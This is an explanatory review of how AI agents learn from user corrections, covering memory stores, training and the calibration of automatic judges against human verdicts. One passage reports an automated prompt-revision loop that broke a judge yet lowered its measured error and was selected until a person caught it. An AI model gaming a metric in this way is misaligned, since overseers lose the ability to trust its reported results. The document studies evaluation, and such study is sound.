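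They also tested good answers in which they had planted a single error, such as a swapped name or a missing condition in a database command. A remark containing the fix raised Gemini's success rate on these by 9.3 points, from 86.3% to 95.6%. Naming the problem without the fix added 6.3 points, and just saying that the answer was wrong added 3.4.

Yet when another judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions of real answers without seeing the remark, it usually chose the uninformed one. To check whether this was a mistake, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at pairs where the informed revision had fixed the issue and the other had not. The judge chose the informed revision in 34% of the 215 such pairs from the large model and 54% of the 274 from the small one.

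They offer two explanations. First, revisions made without a remark tend to polish style, which judges rate highly, while revisions made with one more often change the content. Second, a judge tends to miss errors that it couldn't have fixed itself. Gemini 3 Flash, as judge, picked the right revision 87.7% of the time on planted errors that it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time on errors that it had needed a remark to fix. If that is right, automatic judges undervalue users' remarks in the cases where the remarks add something new.

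This is a serious objection to Liu and colleagues, who relied on a reward model and on GPT-4 as a judge. But the reply also relies on a model to decide whether an issue was "fixed". That model's verdicts agreed well with human checks on planted errors (kappa 0.81), but kappa was only 0.24 on 63 examples from real conversations. Kappa can understate agreement, as with the rare-error labels earlier, so it is hard to judge how bad 0.24 is without the raw agreement figure.

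Even a modest error rate would matter here, because selecting pairs where only one revision passed also selects the checker's mistakes. Suppose both revisions had really fixed 900 of 1,000 issues and the checker got one verdict in ten wrong, at random. It would then report about 81 pairs (900 × 0.9 × 0.1) where only the informed revision succeeded, and the judge would be marked wrong for not detecting a difference that didn't exist.

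The large model's figures give some reason to suspect this. The judge preferred the informed revision 32.5% of the time across all the real conversations, and nearly the same, 34.0%, in the pairs where that revision should always have won. On planted errors, where the checker was reliable, the preference doubled from 27.2% to 54.6%. The judge still missed many real fixes among the planted errors, so the bias exists, but the 34% probably overstates it.

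On real conversations, "fixed" means the revision did what the user asked, so a revision that adopted a user's mistake would count as a success. The filter for general remarks removes some of these cases, but it wasn't designed to check whether each remark was true.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions and did not train a model on them. They expect the benefit to carry over to training. This is plausible, and the gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues found are consistent with it, although some of those gains come from automatic judges of the kind under dispute. For now, there is good evidence that a true and specific remark helps a model repair the answer it refers to, but still little evidence that training on thousands of such remarks improves the model's next answer.

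In a fairer test, developers would train one model on informed revisions and another on uninformed revisions of the same answers, then check both models' new answers for the flagged errors. Developers can correct some of a judge's errors statistically, but they don't need a judge for many workplace tasks. For example, a travel company could give both models new flexible bookings and compare the refunds they offer with the amounts due under the policy.

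## When should a correction be stored in memory instead of trained into the model?

A note in the agent's memory, such as "flexible bookings have their own policy", is added to the model's context, the text the model processes before it responds. Memory suits a refund policy because the policy is a fact about one company, fits in a sentence and may change next year. Training works better when the agent needs to improve at a kind of work that nobody can reduce to a short rule.

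### The life of a stored correction

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, publish the instructions they gave an agent for using Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. With those instructions, the refund agent would write its entry after the case had closed and the worker had corrected it. Anything the agent tries to save mid-conversation is ignored, which keeps confident mistakes out of the memory. The entry has a fixed form:

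> WHEN a customer cancels a flexible-rate booking before the day of arrival, THEN refund the full price.

The condition must be something a future agent can observe, and the action must keep the decisive details word for word. If a detail is missing, the software rejects the entry and lists what to add. In this example, the detail to keep is "the full price" rather than €240, which applies to only one booking. The agent must also leave out customers' names and must not invent a reason for the rule.

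The agent indexes the entry under a question someone might ask mid-case, such as "How much do we refund on a flexible booking?" Later searches match mainly against that question. A search based only on the customer's message could still miss the entry, because customers ask for their money back without naming their rate. Spark's instructions therefore direct the agent to collect the facts before searching, and to search again if the situation changes.

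Once the agent has found the rule, it must follow it or explain why the rule doesn't apply. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes a memory that stores each correction with the conditions for using it, and a selector that can also choose none. In its example, a database query meant to find people aged at least 18 finds only those over 18. The stored fix is right for the next "at least" query but wrong for a query about people over 18. The full-refund rule would also be wrong for a standard booking. When two rules cover similar-looking cases, Spark's agent may merge them into one rule with a branch for each rate.

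Retiring an entry is harder. Suppose that from January, flexible bookings are refundable only until a week before arrival, so the stored refund rule is out of date. Agents using Spark rate the entries they retrieve, which affects how high those entries rank in later searches, and a background process prunes old ones. But the instructions also forbid the agent to weaken a "verified rule" or rate it wrong for being too strict. This protects good rules from an agent's bad guesses, but it would also protect the outdated refund rule. The policy documents take precedence over the memory when the two conflict, but an agent will notice the conflict only if it reads both. It would be safer to link each entry to the policy page it is based on and suspend the entry whenever that page changes.

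### Two earlier systems

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes FBNet, a memory of users' corrections. A fixed model generated scripts, which are lists of steps for everyday goals. One script for seeing an alligator at the zoo allowed driving to come before getting in the car. A user objected, "Get in a car before driving", and the software stored the remark with the faulty script. When a new script was similar enough to the faulty one, a second model, trained for this purpose, turned the stored remark into an edit to the new script.

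On 72 reworded or analogous scripts, FBNet produced exactly the right edit 16.7% of the time, compared with 6.9% for a model without feedback. Supplying the right remark directly raised this to only 22.2%, so applying a remark was a bigger problem than finding it. The strict scoring counted equivalent edits as wrong if they were worded differently. Retrieving the wrong remark sharply reduced accuracy on the main test, where FBNet made the right edit 38% of the time with the right remark and 3% with one meant for another script.

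CIPHER, the method in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, learned from edits without a trained corrector. After each substantial edit, GPT-4 wrote a short description of the preference behind it, such as "bullet points". The software stored the description with a vector, a list of numbers representing the document's content. For each new document, it retrieved the preferences stored for the most similar earlier documents. With a simulated user, this reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Putting the old edits in the prompt instead worked less well and used far more text. Inferring one preference for all documents led to more editing of summaries than no learning, because a user who wants bullet points for Wikipedia pages may want a story for news articles.

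### Learning on the job

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 banking tasks with simulated customers. The agent had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded if the database ended up in the correct state. It attempted every task four times, finishing one round of all the tasks before starting the next. There were three conditions:

- **Baseline:** the agent searches the policy documents but remembers nothing between attempts.
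- **Experience:** after each attempt, the agent learns only whether it succeeded. After a failure it may record what to avoid, but not guess what would have been right.
- **Instruction:** after a failure, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions and a comparison with its own.

The models were Mistral Large, which a company can run on its own computers, and Claude Sonnet 5, which was left out of the experience condition to save money.

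| Model and condition | Tasks solved on first attempt | Tasks solved on fourth attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large, baseline | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Mistral Large, experience | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Mistral Large, instruction | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, baseline | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, instruction | 26 | 48 | 62 |

Over all four attempts, instruction raised Mistral's success rate from 6.4% to 17.0% and Sonnet's from 24.8% to 39.7%. A one-bit verdict raised Mistral's rate only to 10.3%.

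The gains came from repeating the same tasks. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first attempts went barely better than the baseline. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule, so a lesson from one rarely helps with another. Improving on repeated tasks is good enough for flexible bookings, which come up every week, but it isn't evidence that the agent became better at banking in general.

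Mistral never solved 65 of the tasks, even though it received the right actions after every failure. It was also less reliable with instruction, repeating a success on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% with experience. The baseline, which had no memory, repeated its successes 61% of the time because some tasks are easy.

The rules also worked when transferred to the other model. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% when it used the finished memory that Sonnet had built, which was higher than on its fourth attempt with its own rules. Sonnet gained less from Mistral's memory, reaching 31.4%. A company that replaces its model can therefore keep its stored corrections, but would have to repeat any training.

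All of the feedback in this experiment was correct. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong. They rely on Spark's ranking and curation to handle this, but didn't test the effect of either on noise. The instructions would make a wrong correction especially persistent. If the new support worker insisted on €120, the agent would save that as a verified rule and follow its instructions not to soften it.

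### What companies report

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, by Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026), describes a memory used in two of the company's products. The memory's lessons come from the agent's own runs instead of people's corrections, but the maintenance problems are the same.

One often-repeated rule told the agent to keep fetching pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. The staff had to reword the rule by hand. Their software counts how many lessons support a rule, but Jayaram and colleagues point out that the count measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct. They would not run such a memory unattended without a check for wrong or outdated entries.

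The best number of stored rules depended on the model. On AppWorld, a test of tasks across everyday apps, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without memory, 82.7% with a 12-rule summary and 89.3% with all 191 rules. Most of those rules came from a single lesson each, and a short summary would drop an exception such as the flexible rate. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did better with about 29 selected rules (55.4%) than with all 199 of its own (51.2%).

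Memory had mixed results in IBM's CUGA agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it raised task completion from 87.8% to 93.2% and used 36% more tokens. With GPT-4.1, the gain was within the noise. An earlier evaluation had found no significant effect. The staff later discovered that this was because a bug had kept the agent from saving anything, and no one had seen an error.

Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, builds its memory from downvotes, developers' replies to its comments and problems that human reviewers point out. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, a candidate rule takes effect once enough signals support it, and Bugbot disables rules that stop being useful. Cursor reports that this learning has been turned on for more than 110,000 code repositories and has produced more than 44,000 rules, or fewer than one for every two repositories. These figures measure adoption and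 don't show whether reviews improved.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganizes an agent's memory. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or approve changes first. In tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, completion rates rose about sixfold, and the agents remembered things like workarounds for particular file types. Anthropic gives no starting rate, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

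### Memory compared with training

A stored correction can take effect in the next case, while training needs enough examples, computing time and new tests. A stored correction is also easier to undo if the software has kept track of it. Spark derives new entries from groups of related ones, so deleting the refund rule might leave a copy of its content elsewhere. IBM's software once dropped part of each rule's history without warning when it merged rules. Undoing a mistake in the weights usually means returning to an earlier version of the model, which loses everything else the model has learned since.

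For new tasks, the best direct comparison favors training. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, gave a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, a stream of 1,800 AI-research tasks or 2,000 office tasks. A simulated user graded each task once. The researchers then tested the agents on 200 new tasks of each kind:

| Method | What it changes | Research score | Office score |
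| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | Nothing | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | Written skills | 26.9 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | Stored successful cases | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | Weights | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Self-Rewarded Exploration, the researchers' own method, reruns each task seven times in a copy of the user's files, and the original model scores the reruns with criteria based on the user's one piece of feedback. Training did far better on research tasks, but on office tasks CASCADE slightly beat ordinary reinforcement learning. Small models often failed to read or carry out the stored skills, so memory might work better with a larger model. Training didn't noticeably harm the model's general abilities, a common worry about changing weights.

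Conflicting corrections are easier to find in memory, because a person can compare the text of two refund rules but can't find a contradiction by reading the model's weights. *Cortex* (2026) found that later training could disturb earlier edits even when the earlier parameters were frozen, though replaying old queries during training helped.

Written instructions can interfere with each other too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared ways to update Qwen3-8B with facts that had changed on Wikipedia. GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt, learned the most new facts, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With SDFT, a training method, that score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, updated facts with little damage to unchanged ones but did poorly on stock predictions, where the reward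 was noisy. GEPA keeps everything in one prompt, so a memory that retrieves separate entries may avoid some of this interference.

Both approaches can preserve an outdated policy. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that stale and low-quality entries come to dominate search results as a memory grows. According to Jayaram and colleagues, Anthropic's dreaming resolves contradictions by keeping the most recent value. That works when the policy has changed, but not when that value is the new worker's mistake.

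Memory also lets a company choose who receives a correction. "Sign it with my first name" can stay with one worker, while the refund rule goes to every agent. Training a separate model for each worker would be expensive, and the CIPHER paper notes that it could undo the safety testing done on the original. Sharing a correction widely also spreads any mistake in it, so a company-wide rule needs a stricter check than a personal one.

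The flexible-rate rule therefore belongs in memory. If the agent keeps drafting replies before it has considered the booking, whatever the policy, training is more promising because another policy note won't fix that habit. *Position* (2026) argues for using memory for everyday learning and updating the weights infrequently. Infrequent updates would also give staff time to find wrong entries in memory before anyone trains on them.

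## How do human verdicts calibrate an automatic judge?

However a company uses corrections, it needs to know whether its agent is improving. An automatic judge can grade every reply, but it makes systematic mistakes, such as missing fixes it couldn't have made itself.

To deal with these mistakes, the company can have both the staff and the judge grade a calibration set. It can use the results to change the judge so that the judge agrees with people more often. It can also leave the judge unchanged, estimate its error rates, and use them to correct its totals. Or it can adjust the judge's stated confidence so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

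### Tuning the judge to agree with people

Microsoft tunes judges that check automatically written security rules, such as the database queries that look for suspicious activity. Melamed, Zukerman and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, describe the process:

1. An expert marks each output as valid or not valid on one quality, such as usefulness, and writes down why.
2. Software sets aside 60% of the outputs for training, 20% for choosing between versions of the judge's prompt, and 20% for a final test.
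3. The judge grades a small batch of training outputs three times each, and the majority verdict counts.
4. Another language model reads the disagreements, along with the expert's explanations, and revises the judge's criteria.
5. After each pass through the training outputs, the software tries the current prompt on the second group. At the end it keeps the version that did best.
6. The last group, which played no part in the revisions, shows how well the judge agrees with the expert.

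The revising model's instructions prioritize reducing false passes, because a bad rule that passes goes out to every customer, while the agent can rewrite a good rule that fails. A travel company might make the same choice about refund amounts. Melamed and colleagues don't report how often the finished judges agree with the experts.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports agreement between human experts and an automatic judge. The judge grades ChatInvent, an agent at the drug company AstraZeneca that designs molecules and plans how to make them. Five experts scored 30 of ChatInvent's answers on four qualities, including completeness and relevance. The researchers drew examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of these answers and tested the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the other 10. Its agreement with the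 experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure that gives full credit for an exact match and half credit for a near miss.

Ten answers with four scores each make 40 scores, so the gain is 2.5 points out of 40. Moving five scores one notch closer to the experts' would produce that gain, and all five could belong to two answers. The examples may well have helped, but the test is too small to rule out luck. The experts' majority vote also contained no failing scores for relevance or clarity, so the test couldn't show whether the judge would notice an irrelevant or confusing answer.

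The tuned judge was still useful. On 70 further questions, the agent called the right tools 90% of the time, but the judge rated only 43% of the answers as complete. According to the judge's explanations, a common cause was that the agent left out the path to its results file. A developer can confirm that a file path is missing without trusting the judge's score.

### Does rewording the instructions help?

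Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports six rounds of revisions to one judge. Most of Wahi's systems review contracts and other legal documents. The calibration used code instead, because only there did the judge and the reference labels both give scores from 1 to 5. The judge scored 54 directories of code:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
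| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum score for code that leaks memory | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum score for code that never closes its subscriptions | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

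Wahi concludes that rewording the criteria didn't help, but that putting the reasons before the score did, because a judge that gives its score first then generates reasons to fit it. This is plausible, and the average error also fell, but the new order exactly matched the human scores on only three more directories than the original prompt and five more than the previous round.

A bigger problem is that senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. A model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so the table mostly measures agreement between two models. On a tuning subset of 15 directories, the judge had matched 80% of the human scores. If those 15 are among the 54, the final judge matched only 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting on the small subset, but the switch from human to model labels may explain some of it.

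An automated revision loop can also break a judge while lowering its measured error. In an early version of Wahi's system, the revising model replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores, and the software filled in a 3 wherever one was missing. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The software therefore selected the broken prompt as the best, a mistake that a person caught.

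### Training the judge on human ratings

A company with thousands of human verdicts can use them to train its judge. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots, which people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. Their method, soft prompt tuning, puts 32 extra vectors in front of the judge's prompt. The model processes these vectors like words, though they match no real words. Training adjusts the vectors until the judge tends to give the human score. The model's own weights don't change, so a company can keep one small file of vectors for each quality it wants to grade.

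Training raised agreement in all 12 combinations of four models and three qualities. Some gains were large because the untrained judges were very poor. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54 for agreement on toxicity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, partly because it applied the scale in reverse. Giving it the full guidelines that the human raters had used raised this to 0.64 without training. Rewording the instructions can help a lot when a judge misinterprets the task, even though it did little for Wahi's judge. The reported gains from training are slightly inflated because they use the better of two starting points for each judge, chosen on the test data. Repeated runs mostly confirmed the gains.

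*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes Exp-Eval, a system in which Apple researchers trained small models to explain their ratings. One model writes a short assessment under several headings, such as accuracy and coverage, and another predicts the human rating from it. The first model starts by imitating assessments from a much larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for assessments that make the second model more likely to predict the rating people gave.

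The researchers measured how well each judge's ranking of the outputs matched the human ranking, with 1 as a perfect match:

| What people rated | Exp-Eval | Best judge without training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of summaries | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Success of attempts to get harmful instructions from an assistant | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Books | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Generated images | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The differences for summaries and images are within the margin of error. Combining Exp-Eval with a larger judge, and adjusting their weights using human labels on 10% of the items, raised the figure for images to 0.34.

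A judge can rank replies exactly as humans do and still score every reply one point too high, so good agreement on ranking doesn't mean the judge's scores are correct.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 8,000 of March's 10,000 refund replies. The staff check a random 217 of them, and the two sets of verdicts compare like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
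| **Staff pass (167)** | 159 | 8 |
| **Staff fail (50)** | 15 | 35 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of good replies it passes, here 159 out of 167, or 0.95. Its specificity is the share of bad replies it fails, 35 out of 50, or 0.70.

If $\theta$ is the true share of good replies, the judge's passes consist of the good replies it recognized and the bad ones it missed. The observed pass rate $p$ is therefore

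$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sens} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{spec})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} \approx 0.77$$

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to automatic judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show that the judge's bias changes direction. This judge would overstate pass rates below about 86% and understate those above it.

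The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the two error rates are estimated. With 50 known failures, the standard error of the specificity is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 50}$, or about 0.065, so the true specificity could easily be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83. The corrected pass rate would be 71% at the low end of that range and 81% at the high end. The correction moved the estimate by three points, but the corrected estimate could still be off by five or six. Halving the standard error would take 200 known failures.

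Sensitivity is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues' formula for the total variance is

$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of replies only the judge graded, $m_0$ is the number of known bad replies and $m_1$ the number of known good ones. For the refund judge, this gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. If the company ignored the judge and simply took the staff's own pass rate on the 217 replies, the standard error would be 2.9 points. The 10,000 automatic grades have made the answer slightly less precise.

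This also happens with real data. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human verdicts alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to grade.

The denominator in the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how well the judge separates good replies from bad ones. At zero, the judge is as likely to pass a bad reply as a good one, and no correction can work. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for a commercial transaction agent that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reported no failures, nobody could tell without human verdicts whether the agent had made none or the judge had missed them all.

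### Prediction-powered inference

There is a more efficient way to use the same 217 checks. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the average gap between judge and people on the replies that both graded. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) write it as follows in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big)$$

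Here $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on the large set, $m$ is the number of replies in the calibration set, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict on reply $j$, and $Y_j$ is the person's verdict on the same reply. A pass is 1 and a fail is 0. The judge passed 174 of the 217 replies and the staff passed 167, a difference of 7 replies, or 3.2 percentage points. Subtracting 3.2 points from the judge's 80% pass rate on the large set gives 76.8%.

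The method gains precision because it compares the judge and the staff on the same replies. If the 217 happen to include more hard cases than usual, both pass rates fall and the gap between them changes much less. A refinement called PPI++ also gives the judge's contribution a weight, which shrinks toward zero when the judge is poor. The estimate then depends mainly on the human verdicts. These are the standard errors for the refund example:

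| Method | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| Staff verdicts on 217 replies, no judge | 2.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 points |
| PPI++ | 2.1 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what a judge is worth in human labels. With $m$ human verdicts, $N$ replies in total and a squared correlation of $\rho^2$ between judge and people, PPI++ does as well as

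$$\frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

human verdicts would alone. The squared correlation in the refund example is about 0.47, so the 217 checks are worth about 400. Arawjo recommends a value of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using below 0.2.

The staff need to choose the replies at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume the choice doesn't depend on earlier results. In a support team it often does, because people open the cases that look wrong. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works if the calibration set contains extra failures, as long as they are typical. Failures that customers complain about may not be typical, since a mistake obvious to a customer is probably also easier for the judge to catch.

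Arawjo suggests at least 30 human verdicts for each agent version being compared, and never fewer than 15. These must be separate from the verdicts the company used to tune the judge, because a judge will look more accurate than it is on examples that shaped its prompt. Even glancing at where the judge and the humans disagree and then adjusting a sentence of the prompt counts as tuning.

The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. In one of Arawjo's simulations, their agreement had a kappa of 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect" on the common scale. Yet tests on the judge's raw verdicts falsely detected a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Grading more replies narrows the error bars but doesn't reduce the judge's bias, so a small bias can look like a real difference.

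### How sure is the judge?

A corrected pass rate describes the month's replies as a group. To decide whether a person should check a particular reply, the company needs to know how likely the judge is to be right about it.

A judge's confidence can be the probability it assigns to the word "pass", a confidence score it outputs, or the share of repeated runs that reach the same verdict. If the judge writes an explanation first, as in Wahi's last round, the explanation usually determines the verdict, so the probability of the final word is often close to 1 even when the verdict is wrong. Repeated runs can also produce the same mistake. In the drug-discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was very consistent between runs, but it was too strict in all seven cases where it disagreed with the experts about completeness.

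Temperature scaling, which a Cornell team popularized for neural networks in 2017, adjusts confidence with a single number $T$:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the judge's confidence, $c'$ is the adjusted confidence and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A $T$ above 1 moves every confidence toward 50%. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the human verdicts in the calibration set most likely.

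The refund judge agreed with the staff on 194 of the 217 replies, or 89%. For simplicity, suppose it reported 96% confidence every time. A $T$ of 1.5 would lower that 96% to 89%. On later replies, the same $T$ would lower 99% to 96% and 70% to 64%. The verdicts don't change, so the judge is no more accurate than before.

Temperature scaling estimates only one number, so it needs fairly few labels, but it can't adjust different kinds of verdict separately. The refund judge was right about 91% of the replies it passed (159 of 174) and 81% of those it failed (35 of 43), but temperature scaling gives a confidence of 89% for both. An older method, Platt scaling, adds a second number that can separate passes from fails. Neither method would help if the judge were overconfident only about flexible bookings, unless the company had enough of those cases to adjust them separately.

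Adjusted confidence makes it possible to send doubtful cases to people. Suppose a check costs €3 of staff time and a wrong reply that reaches a customer costs €60. A check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. At the judge's reported confidence of 96%, the expected loss is €2.40 and the reply goes out unchecked. At the true figure of 91%, the expected loss is €5.40, so a person should check the reply.

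Human verdicts can also train a separate model to predict where the judge will go wrong. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 68% of them. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the judge would agree with people on a given comparison, so they could keep the labels that were likely to be reliable. They used it to improve overall estimates, but a support team could use the same kind of prediction to decide which replies to check.

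When staff check only doubtful cases, they don't see the replies that the judge passes with high confidence, including those it gets wrong, and their verdicts no longer cover a random sample of replies. The company still needs people to check some high-confidence verdicts at random, both to catch those mistakes and to keep its corrections valid.

### When the work or the standards change

A calibration set covers one judge grading one agent's work by one set of standards. Janusko and colleagues point out that guidelines, users' expectations and chatbots all change after a company sets up its judge.

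Suppose the company releases a better agent in May, and the true share of good replies rises from 77% to 90%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will pass 88.5% of replies. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity recovers the true 90%. Prediction-powered inference with the March checks still subtracts 3.2 points and gives about 85%, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected 88.5%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the older sensitivity and specificity correction, despite its lower precision.

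But a new agent can also change the judge's error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that deficit to 33 points. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, though it did somewhat better with Qwen's. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

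Users of these corrections sometimes have to assume that the judge's error rates on the calibration set also apply to other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had raised similar points. On a calibration set, it correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. That set contained no pairs of two human reviewers, so the paper describes applying the same error rates to such pairs as plausible but untested.

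A change of policy is harder to detect. If the refund deadline for flexible bookings moves, a judge whose prompt contains last year's examples will keep passing replies that grant full refunds no longer due. Its confidence will stay high, because nothing about the replies looks unusual. Retesting it on last year's human verdicts won't reveal the problem either, since those verdicts follow the old policy. The same happens when a new team leader wants shorter replies and nobody writes the preference down.

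How much human work a change requires depends on what changed:

| Change | What the company needs |
| --- | --- |
| New judge model or prompt | The new judge's grades on the replies that staff have already checked |
| New version of the agent | Staff verdicts on a random sample of its replies |
| New policy or standards | Revised examples for the judge, and new verdicts wherever the old ones no longer apply |

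A new judge is the easiest change to handle because, as Fiedler notes, either correction can reuse the existing human labels once the new judge has graded the same items. For the other changes, a company could have staff check a small random sample of replies every month. With 50 checks a month, the pass rate from the staff's verdicts has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the company would notice a sudden collapse at once but might not notice a slow decline for many months.

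## What happens when support staff label an agent's output as they work?

Airbnb had support staff label AI drafts as they answered customers, which goes further than a monthly sample. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and a pilot with 40 staff serving US customers. The "agent" in the title is the human support worker. The AI searches Airbnb's documents and drafts replies, and the worker decides what to send.

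### One case, four labels

Imagine the refund request for the flexible booking arriving in this system. One model searches about 10,000 documents, including policies, guides and past cases, and keeps 75. A second model ranks these and passes the best eight to a third, which writes the drafts. The worker sees two drafts in random order. Suppose both offer €120, because the search missed the policy on flexible bookings. She records four things:

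| Label | What she enters | What it helps to improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred reply | Draft A is "better" than draft B (the other grades are "slightly better" and "significantly better") | Drafting |
| Adoption and reason | Not used: "wrong policy, this is a flexible rate" | Drafting |
| Relevance of the sources | Booking details relevant, standard refund policy not relevant | Search and ranking |
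| Missing knowledge | The policy on flexible bookings | Search |

The second label shows that A, though preferred, wasn't good enough to send. The last two show that the search was at fault, so nobody has to work that out later from the log.

### From labels to retrained models

A human expert and a language model then compare the labels with what the worker told the customer. They look for four kinds of contradiction:

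- The worker preferred one draft but used the other.
- She rejected a draft for its formatting, then sent a reply with the same formatting.
- She marked a policy as irrelevant but gave advice based on it.
- She gave the customer an important detail, such as a refund amount, without recording it as missing knowledge.

Fixed rules then remove labels with low review scores and pairs in which one draft was only slightly better. An automatic judge also removes examples that don't follow the prompt well. This automatic filtering removed 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the drafting model.

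The remaining labels train the three models. The search model learns to match customers' messages with documents staff marked relevant, and not with those they marked irrelevant. The ranking model learns to predict whether each document is relevant. The drafting model trains on the preference pairs with ORPO, which teaches it to imitate the better draft and avoid the worse one.

The drafting model's examples are half new and half old. Compared with training on new labels only, mixing old and new labels raised the share of relevant documents among the top eight by 4% on recent data and 8% on older data.

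Finally, Airbnb tests the retrained models and deploys them to produce the next drafts for staff to label. An update took weeks with live labels, compared with three months under Airbnb's earlier offline method, in which annotators labeled logged and simulated cases in spreadsheets and a labeling tool.

### What did the pilot achieve?

The 40 workers labeled more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 cases each per day. If all of them had worked at that rate, they would have needed about twelve working days. They had time to label because they answered customers through a messaging service that allowed hours for a reply.

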